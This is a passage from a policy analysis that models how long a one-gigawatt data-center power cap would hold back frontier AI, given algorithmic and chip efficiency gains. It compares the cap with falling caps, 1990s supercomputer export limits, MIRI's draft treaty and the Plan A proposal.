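The Chinese cases leave largely open how fast capped developers could move the frontier on their own. Epoch notes that modern language models, scaling laws (the rules that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. This is some evidence that abundant compute helps with discovery, but those companies also had the money and prestige to attract researchers, and the ideas may not have needed much compute. DeepSeek has produced important methods of its own, including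 GRPO, now a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

A developer under a 1 GW cap would also have nearly 400 times the power of DeepSeek-V3's cluster. Some of the 4.2-fold yearly fall in power between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 would surely continue, since part of it came from better chips and ordinary improvements in training. In its report, DeepSeek acknowledges distillation only from its own R1 model. Text from other companies' models may also have entered the training data, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

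China's experience is a better guide to a cap that only one country adopts. Developers in that country could still study foreign models, train on their outputs and rent foreign chips unless the law also forbade it. They might stay within a year of the frontier for some time, but only while foreign companies and governments allowed that access.

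## How many years a one-gigawatt cap would bind

How long a 1 GW cap prevents AI from reaching a capability depends on how far the power that capability requires today exceeds 1 GW, and on how fast better algorithms and chips reduce that requirement.

### The time until a target fits

Suppose that training a model with some target capability would take R gigawatts of IT power today. With a 1 GW cap, R is also the gap ratio. Let a be the yearly algorithmic gain and h the yearly gain in computation per watt. After t years, better algorithms have divided the FLOP needed by aᵗ, and better chips have divided the power needed per FLOP by hᵗ. The target fits under the cap when these gains together equal the original gap:

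(a × h)ᵗ = R

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

t = ln R / (ln a + ln h)

If a = 3 and h = 1.4, for example, the power needed falls 4.2-fold a year, and a tenfold gap closes in 2.30 / (1.10 + 0.34) = 1.6 years. Training power fell at the same rate between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, though DeepSeek was catching up with a model that already existed.

The table holds h at 1.4, the long-run trend for AI chips. It assumes the developer trains on one full site with the newest chips and does not lengthen the run. The results are calculated from the formula, not taken from any published forecast.

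| Yearly algorithmic gain (a) | What it represents | Years if R = 10 | Years if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Upper end of the likely range | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | Middle case | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Lower end of the likely range | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Slow case | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 1.6 | Rate for small models with fixed data | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.26 | Progress slows in proportion to compute growth | 4.1 | 8.1 |
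| 1 | Frozen algorithms | 6.8 | 13.7 |

Across the likely range of algorithmic progress, a tenfold gap closes in 10 to 19 months and a hundredfold gap in 21 to 39 months. In the middle case, algorithms account for about five sixths of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and chips account for the rest.

The 1.26 row applies the rule from Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, but at a single capped site it would grow only 1.4-fold, the rate at which chips improve. That is 21% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale, so algorithmic progress would slow from threefold a year to 1.26-fold (3 raised to the power 0.21). This row is probably too pessimistic for a cap on single sites, because it would not restrict experiments elsewhere, and more plausible for a limit on each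 company's total computing.

Freezing algorithms would require a ban on much of AI research. *The Closing Window* discusses how governments might enforce one, for instance by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. If such a ban held, the cap could bind for a long time. Closing a hundredfold gap with better chips alone would take nearly all the efficiency gains likely from current kinds of chips by 2040, and a thousandfold gap might never close without a new kind of hardware.

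### The size of the gap

All these results depend on the gap ratio, R, which nobody knows for any dangerous capability. A gigawatt of hardware like that at Colossus 2 can complete about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision. If R were 10, the target would therefore take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms, and if R were 100, it would take about 8 × 10²⁹. These figures are roughly 80 and 800 times the public guesses for the frontier runs of early 2026. No test or theory shows whether training a system that could, for example, run AI research without human help would take closer to the lower figure, closer to the higher one, or less than either.

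Regulators have already had to set a reporting threshold without this information. In 2023 the US government told companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) explains that the government chose this number because it was higher than any publicly known model had used, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Scharre described the capabilities and risks of models that size as "entirely unknown". Training Grok 4 has since used about five times the threshold, so researchers can now study models of that size, but they still cannot say how much compute the next dangerous capability will take.

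R also depends on which systems governments want to restrain. *The Closing Window* argues that they should restrain systems that could substantially help to build a catastrophically dangerous AI, as well as those that could cause the harm directly. A model that speeds up AI research may need much less compute than one that could cause a catastrophe itself. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it run for longer, so a smaller training run may be enough to reach a dangerous capability.

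An intermediate model of this kind would also make a rise, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. Suppose the feared system has a gap ratio of 100, and a model with a ratio of only 3 could triple the speed of algorithmic progress. If a starts at 3, the intermediate model fits under the cap after 9 months. The yearly algorithmic gain then rises to 27-fold, and the remaining gap closes in another 12 months, so the feared system arrives after 21 months instead of 39. Tripling the speed is an assumption, but Forethought's formula would allow up to about 30 times the current speed at one setting, even with compute fixed.

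The next table shows how much each assumption matters, starting from the middle case, in which a tenfold gap closes in 14 months.

| Change to the middle case | Months until the target fits |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Gap ratio of 3 | 7 |
| Gap ratio of 100 | 28 |
| Gap ratio of 1,000 | 43 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 10 |
| Algorithms improve 2-fold a year | 27 |
| Computation per watt improves 1.65-fold a year | 13 |
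| Computation per watt improves 1.27-fold a year | 15 |
| 4-bit training doubles computation per watt | 10 |
| Cap covers total facility power, 1.4 times IT power | 16 |
| Site's chips are two years behind the newest | 18 |
| Ten linked sites, with no loss from splitting the run | 0 |

The rate of chip improvement, which researchers know fairly well, has little effect on how long the cap would bind. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more, and estimates of it differ severalfold. The gap ratio, R, has the widest range, and probably no one can narrow it before building the system in question. But even a large error in R has a fairly small effect on the time. Each further factor of ten adds 14 months in the middle case, so a government that underestimated the gap by a factor of 100 would be wrong by 28 months.

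### Older chips and linked sites

If a site's chips are always d years behind the newest, the formula becomes:

t = (ln R + d × ln h) / (ln a + ln h)

If the owner replaces the chips every four years, they are two years old on average. This adds 4 months to the time needed to close the gap in the middle case, 6 months if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and the full two years if algorithms don't improve. Chip improvements also arrive only at each replacement. With no improvement in algorithms, a tenfold gap would therefore close at the second replacement, after eight years, instead of after 6.8 years.

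Retrofitting an old building could add to the delay, but under a facility cap a company could instead put the newest chips in a new building of the permitted size. Slow retrofitting would therefore matter mainly if new construction were banned.

Linking sites has a much larger effect. If a developer can train on n sites at the limit without any loss, the power available is n gigawatts, and the time becomes:

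t = (ln R − ln n) / (ln a + ln h)

Using ten sites closes a tenfold gap immediately and reduces a hundredfold gap to tenfold. If the sites exchange updates only occasionally, the losses that Epoch AI cites would make ten sites equivalent to about 6.4 without those losses. The tenfold gap would then shrink to about 1.6-fold, and better algorithms and chips would close the rest in three months in the middle case.

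Before linking sites, the developer has to have them. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. Ten would cost about $410 billion, roughly half of what Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together expect to invest in 2026. A site takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. A company starting with no sites could close a tenfold gap sooner by waiting for better algorithms than by building. Linking would save more than a year if the gap were hundredfold, or if the company already had several sites under way.

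Much of the capacity now planned would comply with a one-gigawatt cap. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW each.

### How much delay the cap causes

The years in the first table overstate what the cap achieves, because even uncapped developers would need time to reach the target. Let s be the yearly growth in the power of the largest site. If an uncapped developer starts with a 1 GW site and trains on the largest site available, the target arrives after:

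t = ln R / (ln a + ln h + ln s)

The delay the cap causes is the difference between this time and the capped one. A doubling every ten months makes s about 2.3, which gives these results:

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Months to target without a cap (R = 10) | Months with the cap (R = 10) | Delay in months (R = 10) | Delay in months (R = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
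| 3 | 12 | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 without the cap, 1.26 with it | 12 | 49 | 37 | 73 |

In the first three rows, the cap does not affect algorithmic progress, and it delays a tenfold target by only a few months. In the last row, the cap also slows algorithmic progress, and the delay grows to three years. Most of a cap's value could therefore come from slowing research, if it has that effect. This is a reason to prefer limits on total computing, which also restrict experiments, over limits on single sites.

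Even these estimates may overstate the delay from a cap adopted today, because frontier runs still seem to use only part of the largest sites. If they now use 250 MW and their power grows 2.3-fold a year, they would take 20 months to reach a gigawatt. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, uncapped developers would reach the tenfold target at about that time, so the cap would not delay it. The cap would delay the hundredfold target by 7 months instead of 14.

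### Weaker against a target, stronger against rivals

Better algorithms and chips help a capped developer reach a fixed target, but they do not help it keep up with an uncapped one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. A developer invests an amount i in computing. Hardware turns the investment into a compute budget b, and algorithms turn the budget into performance p:

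b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given performance takes less investment, which the paper calls the access effect. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys better performance, which the paper calls the performance effect. This helps large investors as well as small ones, so the large ones usually stay ahead and reach each new capability first.

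The paper measures investment in dollars, but the same reasoning applies to watts. For a developer who uses a single site, a facility cap fixes investment, i, at one gigawatt. Because of the access effect, one gigawatt will eventually be enough to train a model to any fixed level of performance. The performance effect improves the best model a capped site can train, but it also improves the best model a larger site can train.

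Three years of progress with a = 3 and h = 1.4 would multiply the effective compute of a capped site by 74. Any target with a gap ratio below 74, including the tenfold target, would then be reachable under the cap. Over the same period, an uncapped site whose power doubled every ten months would have grown to 12 GW, and its effective compute would have risen about 900-fold. Capped developers would therefore have a twelfth as much compute as their uncapped rivals.

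To turn this ratio into time, one can ask how long ago the uncapped frontier was at the capped developer's present level. After T years under the cap:

lag = T × ln s / (ln a + ln h + ln s)

For T = 3, the lag is 1.1 years. The capped developer would need longer, about 1.7 years, to reach the frontier's current level, because its effective compute grows more slowly than the frontier's. Both numbers are proportional to T, so the lag grows by about 4.4 months for every year the cap stays in place. If algorithms improve 5-fold a year, the lag after three years is 0.9 years.

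The 12-fold difference in compute corresponds to a capability difference of only about 0.42 units on the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, or roughly three quarters of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That scale assumes that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, however large the run already is.

The calculation also assumes that capped and uncapped developers share the same algorithms. If only one country had a cap, foreign companies might keep their best methods secret. If this secrecy cut the capped developers' algorithmic gain to 1.26-fold a year while their rivals' stayed at 3-fold, the capped developers would be 2.3 years behind after three years.

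A growing lag matters most where developers compete directly and less for tasks with a performance ceiling. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and others catch up. Some dangerous capabilities could work the same way, since a model good enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere.

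Under a worldwide cap, no developer would fall behind uncapped competitors. But the cap could remove some of the warning that large developers now provide about dangerous capabilities. In the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown, the largest investors reach a dangerous capability first, and governments can use the time before it spreads to prepare defenses. If every leading company trained at the same limit, several might reach the capability at about the same time.

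The economic cost of obeying the cap would probably grow as well. An Epoch AI essay argued that more efficient training would increase demand for chips, contrary to what some commentators expected after DeepSeek released its R1 model. It noted that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving. Better algorithms make a large training run more valuable, as long as they still work at that scale. Companies could therefore have stronger reasons each year to get the cap raised, even as it did less to keep them from any fixed capability.

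### If sites would have grown more slowly anyway

The 12-fold ratio assumes that the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, but there are reasons to expect slower growth. Morales, reporting on a study by the International Energy Agency, writes that electricity production and distribution can barely keep up with AI data centers. Epoch AI's construction data show growth of about 1.5-fold a year once planned sites are included.

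Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year between planning and deployment. A lab would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 on the simple trend, but around 2035 with the longer lead times. The estimate is a best guess, and Colossus 1, which took only 122 days to build, shows that a determined company can move much faster. The estimate also covers a lab's whole stock of compute, so the largest training run could grow faster for a while if the lab gave it a larger share of that stock.

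Chip supply also limits how fast the largest site can grow. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest site's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so the largest site has taken a rising share of new chips, which cannot continue forever. If its computing capacity grew only as fast as chip sales, and computation per watt improved 1.4-fold a year, its electrical power would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

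| Yearly growth in power of largest site | Basis | Power after three years, relative to the cap | Lag (years) | Time to match the frontier's level (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | Record sites since 2024 | 12 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2-fold | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.8-fold | Growth in chip sales | 5.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.5-fold | Completed and planned sites together | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

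All the rows use a = 3 and h = 1.4. The 2-fold rate comes from Pilz and colleagues' study of AI supercomputers, which projects a 9 GW machine in 2030 if the trend continues. Cutting growth in site power from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold reduces the uncapped site's final size by a factor of 3.6 but shortens the lag by only about five months. Uncertainty in the past trend has a similar effect on the lag. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data on the computing capacity of record sites, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year, which would put the lag at 0.8 to 1.4 years.

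Construction plans allow a check over a shorter period. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. A developer limited to 1 GW would then be about five months behind one that used all of Fairwater, and would take seven months to reach the level the other developer had at that point. That is a small disadvantage for a company, similar to the current gap between Chinese and American models.

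### How published forecasts compare

Scharre's 2024 study comes closest to the calculation here. Scharre assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months and that hardware performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. These gains, about 2.7-fold and 1.4-fold a year, together cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of nearly 1,000 in five years. The formula with a = 3 gives 4.8 years for the same factor. The inputs are nearly the same, so this agreement does not confirm either result.

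Scharre also considered developers who can't get better chips, such as Chinese companies under perfectly enforced export controls. Their costs would be about ten times those of frontier developers by 2027, and Scharre expected them to trail the frontier by two to three years. With a = 2.7 and h = 1, the formula gives 2.3 years for a tenfold gap. Chinese developers have trailed by roughly four to eight months. They got many restricted chips by smuggling or renting them, and algorithms have probably improved faster than Scharre assumed. A similar forecast for a cap could be wrong for the same reasons.

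*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, projects that the cost of training at the level of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold will fall below $100,000 before 2030. Scharre's rates give a similar figure, with the cost falling from $155 million in 2024 to about $60,000 in 2030. By then, thousands of organizations could afford that capability, and a fixed limit on compute would no longer protect against it.

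*The Closing Window* is more pessimistic, arguing that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well as compute. The formula gives so short a time only if the gap is small or algorithmic progress is very fast. With a gap ratio of 3, the middle case gives 7 months. With a ratio of 10 and the 60-fold yearly gain at the top of the paper's range, it gives 6 months, but that rate describes developers catching up with existing models. For a capability nobody has reached, the paper's "few months" looks too short unless the gap is small. But its argument for caution does not depend on the exact number of months. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and no government could be sure that every copy was gone, so an overestimate of R could be impossible to correct.

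*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives a reason a cap might remain useful after the target fits under it. The pace of algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a given level of risk spreads to smaller training runs, because the risk from a given capability can change. If hospitals, software companies and governments improve their defenses, a model that would be dangerous today may be tolerable in three years. This applies only to harms that people can defend against.

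*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model of a pause agreement between two rival countries. Each country can answer a secret violation only if it has time to respond before the violator catches up. During the pause, neither country's AI models improve, but both countries keep adding compute, so a violator could advance faster once it started. In the main example, compute doubles every six months, and the time the weaker country would need to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

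As warning time shrinks, a country needs more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth joining. These dates rest on assumed costs and benefits, and Gan presents them as an illustration. It is a coincidence that the 18.9 months nearly match the 19 months for a tenfold gap at a = 3.

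But the mechanism applies to a facility cap, which would let each country keep adding permitted sites full of newer chips. The more sites a country had, the faster it could exceed the cap by linking them. A treaty could therefore lose its members' support before a single site could reach the target capability. With a hundredfold gap and algorithms improving 3-fold a year, one site would need 39 months to reach the target, twice as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example.

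## Lowering the cap as efficiency improves

A government could try to keep a cap from weakening by lowering it on a schedule, so that the best model a single site can train stays about as capable as before. The cap would have to fall as fast as algorithms and chips improve. If a is again the yearly algorithmic gain and h the yearly gain in computation per watt, the cap after t years is:

cap = 1 GW / (a × h)ᵗ

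With a = 3 and h = 1.4, the combined gain is 4.2-fold a year. The other rows use the slow, middle and upper cases for algorithms.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Cap after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | Months until 100 MW | Months until 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 357 MW | 128 MW | 46 MW | 16 MW | 27 | 54 |
| 3 | 238 MW | 57 MW | 14 MW | 3 MW | 19 | 39 |
| 5 | 143 MW | 20 MW | 3 MW | 0.4 MW | 14 | 28 |
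| 10 | 71 MW | 5 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.03 MW | 10 | 21 |

The last two columns repeat the times developers would need to close gaps of 10 and 100 under a fixed cap, because the arithmetic is the same.

### What would happen to existing sites

If the cap fell 4.2-fold a year, after one year it would be almost exactly 237 MW, the size of Google's site in Nebraska, which was the largest AI data center in August 2024. New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, would have to switch off or move more than three quarters of its hardware. After two years, Huawei's 170 MW site at Horinger would be three times the size of the cap. After four years, the cap would be close to the 2.6 MW of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, and about 27 of NVIDIA's 120 kW racks would reach it.

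At Epoch AI's prices, cutting a 1 GW site to 238 MW after one year would leave about $9 billion of buildings, land and utilities idle, and the owner would have to find another place for $20 billion of servers and network equipment. Companies that believed in the schedule would immediately stop building large sites, because the cap would be 238 MW or lower by the time a new site reached a gigawatt.

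Companies would probably build many small sites instead. Running the world's roughly 30 GW of AI data centers would take about 530 sites at a cap of 57 MW, 2,200 at 14 MW and 9,300 at 3 MW. Most would serve customers, but a developer could also link some of them for training. Ten linked sites would have as much power as the cap allowed a single site 19 months earlier.

The schedule would therefore push AI computing into data centers of the sizes that are hardest for outsiders to monitor. Epoch finds sites under about 100 MW harder to spot, and the cap would reach that level in 19 months. It would reach 10 MW after a little over three years. About 500 data centers are larger than that, according to an estimate cited in 2025, so inspectors would have to tell AI sites apart from hundreds of ordinary ones. Data centers unrelated to AI are commonly a few megawatts in size.

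### Choosing the rate

The schedule works only if regulators know how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates differ severalfold. Suppose regulators plan for a 4.2-fold combined annual gain and the true figure is 7-fold. After three years, a permitted site would have 4.6 times the effective compute regulators intended. If the true figure is 2.8-fold, it would have 30% of the intended amount, and companies would have given up a lot of capacity unnecessarily.

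Progress is also uneven. A regulator would have to bring forward 19 months of reductions to offset a tenfold jump like the one estimated for the first reasoning models. Lowering the cap yearly would add a smaller problem, because a site's effective compute would grow 4.2-fold between reductions. Monthly cuts of about 11% would avoid that. But Epoch's estimates of site power can be off by a factor of 1.4, so a regulator could not tell from satellite images whether an owner had skipped the last two cuts.

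Lowering the cap would shrink the largest permitted run threefold a year in FLOP. Algorithms that save more compute at larger scale would then lose some of their benefit, so the cap might not have to fall quite so fast.

A stricter goal is to keep other developers from reproducing the best permitted model with less power. This would require lowering the cap much faster. At MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 45 MW after one year and 2 MW after two.

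A limit on training compute is harder to enforce than a power cap, but it would not have to fall as fast, because better chips do not change how many FLOP a model needs. With a = 3, the compute limit would shrink to 1/81 of its starting value in four years, while the power cap would shrink to 1/311.

### The export limits on supercomputers

The United States once set a computing limit that it had to keep revising. In the 1990s, it required exporters to get a license before selling powerful computers to certain countries, including China, Russia and India. The government measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and set a lower limit for military buyers.

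| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The reason was much the same each time. Manufacturers would soon be selling ordinary business computers faster than the old limit, and the government could not control exports of a product that was for sale everywhere. The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in a little over six years, with most of the increase coming after July 1999, when the limit rose about threefold a year. In 2006 the Commerce Department also replaced MTOPS as the unit because it no longer reflected how modern computers performed.

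Regulators changed the export limits five times in two and a half years, so they can evidently revise a technical limit often. But every change loosened the rule, so nobody had to give up a computer, and the manufacturers wanted the increases. An AI cap would have to tighten at a similar pace, and each reduction would make some existing data centers illegal. Improving technology strengthened the case of the companies that lobbied for higher export limits, but under a falling cap similar companies would lobby to stop the reductions.

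A 1997 law made the government wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before it could raise a threshold related to the export rules. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. If a cap had the same 180-day wait, effective compute at a permitted site would double before each correction took effect. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the export controls ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that exceeded the limit. Linking sites would weaken a facility cap in the same way.

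### MIRI's draft agreement

One response to the erosion of a cap is to set it very low from the start and restrict the research that would erode it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would do both. The coalition would aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, for as long as nobody knows how to build it safely. They think that could take decades.

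The draft limits training compute. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the thresholds:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are far below current practice. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the prohibited amount of compute, and a gigawatt of H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. To enforce the limits, the coalition would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 21 kW, including their servers. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab.

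MIRI gives several reasons for starting so low. Scaling laws can't show how much compute a superintelligence would need, because they assume fixed algorithms and data and predict a model's loss rather than its capabilities. Current models may also be close to some dangerous capabilities. MIRI compares this uncertainty to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also expects such an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model.

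The thresholds can change without a new treaty. A technical body would update them as AI develops, based partly on secret tests of new models, and its director could make emergency changes that last up to 30 days. Longer changes would need unanimous approval from an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction, and companies in each country would ask it to do so.

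The main argument for restricting research is that lowering the thresholds would not be enough by itself. According to Scher and colleagues, if algorithms improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks by two-thirds each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be smaller than a single H100 within three years. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the threshold would fall to the level of home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

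They also worry that a single research invention can bring years of progress with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the average rate. Their other worry is that a method unrelated to today's deep learning might need so little compute that limits on chips would not matter.

The draft would therefore restrict research on training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and their manufacture, and on training spread over many sites. Together, these restrictions cover most of the ways a cap becomes less effective. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work,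 which they think makes interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering practical. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in monitored training runs, and a new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence of illegal research.

How long the 10²⁴ limit would constrain frontier AI depends largely on whether these restrictions hold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model like Grok 4 would fit under the limit in less than six years, or in less than three if they improved tenfold a year.

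One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that lawmakers may dismiss its thresholds as extreme because they are far below those in current law, which are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety, and agreed that the existing thresholds probably reflect what was politically possible. Another reader thought superintelligence might be possible with just 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100. This reader argued that no government could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on enforcing it.

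MIRI says that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. It falls back on the argument that such a cluster would have to run continuously for 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone might notice it in that time. The delay offers some protection at this higher threshold but almost none at the lower one, which the same cluster would pass in about a week.

The most serious drawbacks are political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and chips, that the United States would lose its lead, and that the world would miss some benefits of better AI. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

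### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes letting computing grow and holding back algorithms instead. It sets out this plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

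Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would take control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The forecasters think the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips would go to data centers that both countries can audit, where companies would keep training models up to a capability ceiling that the governments raise together. By the project's estimate, a secret program using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

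The argument for advancing AI through more compute rather than better algorithms is that governments can monitor chips but can't contain ideas. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a defender of the plan wrote that algorithms spread to secret projects and compute does not. A facility cap does the reverse, because it limits compute, which inspectors can see, and leaves algorithms free to improve.

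Plan A would slow the erosion without ending it. Astral Codex Ten warns that a model that needs a city-sized data center today may later need only academic hardware. No deal between distrustful countries could survive that, it argues, because anyone could hide a few machines. Preventing this completely might take authoritarian measures or a slowdown of the whole economy, so the plan aims to finish its work within a decade or two. That timeline seems about right if algorithms improve slowly. A gigawatt of Colossus 2-type hardware equals about 1.18 million H100s. Algorithms would have to reduce the compute needed about 74,000-fold before the same training run fit on 16 H100s. That would take ten years at 3-fold a year, seven at 5-fold and five at 10-fold.

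Consumer electronics could become a problem sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if output of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan would have governments limit production with tradable permits, redesign the chips so they can't train AI, or do both.

The most serious objection is that if the deal collapses, the computing added under it would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster, much quicker. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this computing to dry wood piled up inside a city with a fire at the gates. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the project's estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.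 If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the plan, and in 2040 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Banned algorithms would add to the danger because companies would have published them, so a country that left the deal could start using all of them at once. Davidson also thinks the growing stockpile makes the deal more likely to collapse, because each country would fear that the other could win within a week and would be tempted to move first.

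A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong replied that the larger speedups are impossible because some research has to wait for results. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips won't produce its first results any sooner. This is a strong objection to a 600-fold speedup, since finishing a year of progress in a day would require removing nearly every such delay. It is a weaker objection to a 25-fold one, and even a tenfold speedup would leave governments only about five weeks to respond to a year's worth of progress.

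The plan tries to deter cheating by making each country's data centers easy for the other to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, near China, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the computers within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Both countries would lose their data centers if the other side retaliated, and the cheater could copy its models elsewhere first. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction starts, which would make countries reluctant to sign.

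Davidson suggests freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. That would remove the stockpile. Governments could still add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. But better software leaks to secret projects, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small, efficient ones that do not. Davidson leans toward this option but is unsure. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that a version that mainly limits compute would answer the objection and be easier to enforce.

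A freeze on all AI hardware would limit total computing. A cap on each facility, even a falling one, would not prevent stockpiling, because companies could keep adding sites.

Dean and Larsen, who helped write the plan, have since proposed a milder limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would log all their computing and limit the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They think robust audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Larsen estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, the one in the example would make it about 2.5 times slower.

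No data center would have to shrink under this rule. But a fixed share also becomes less restrictive over time, because companies keep adding chips. If a company's total computing doubled every year, its capability research would return to its original amount of compute in 21 months, and regulators would have to lower the share again.
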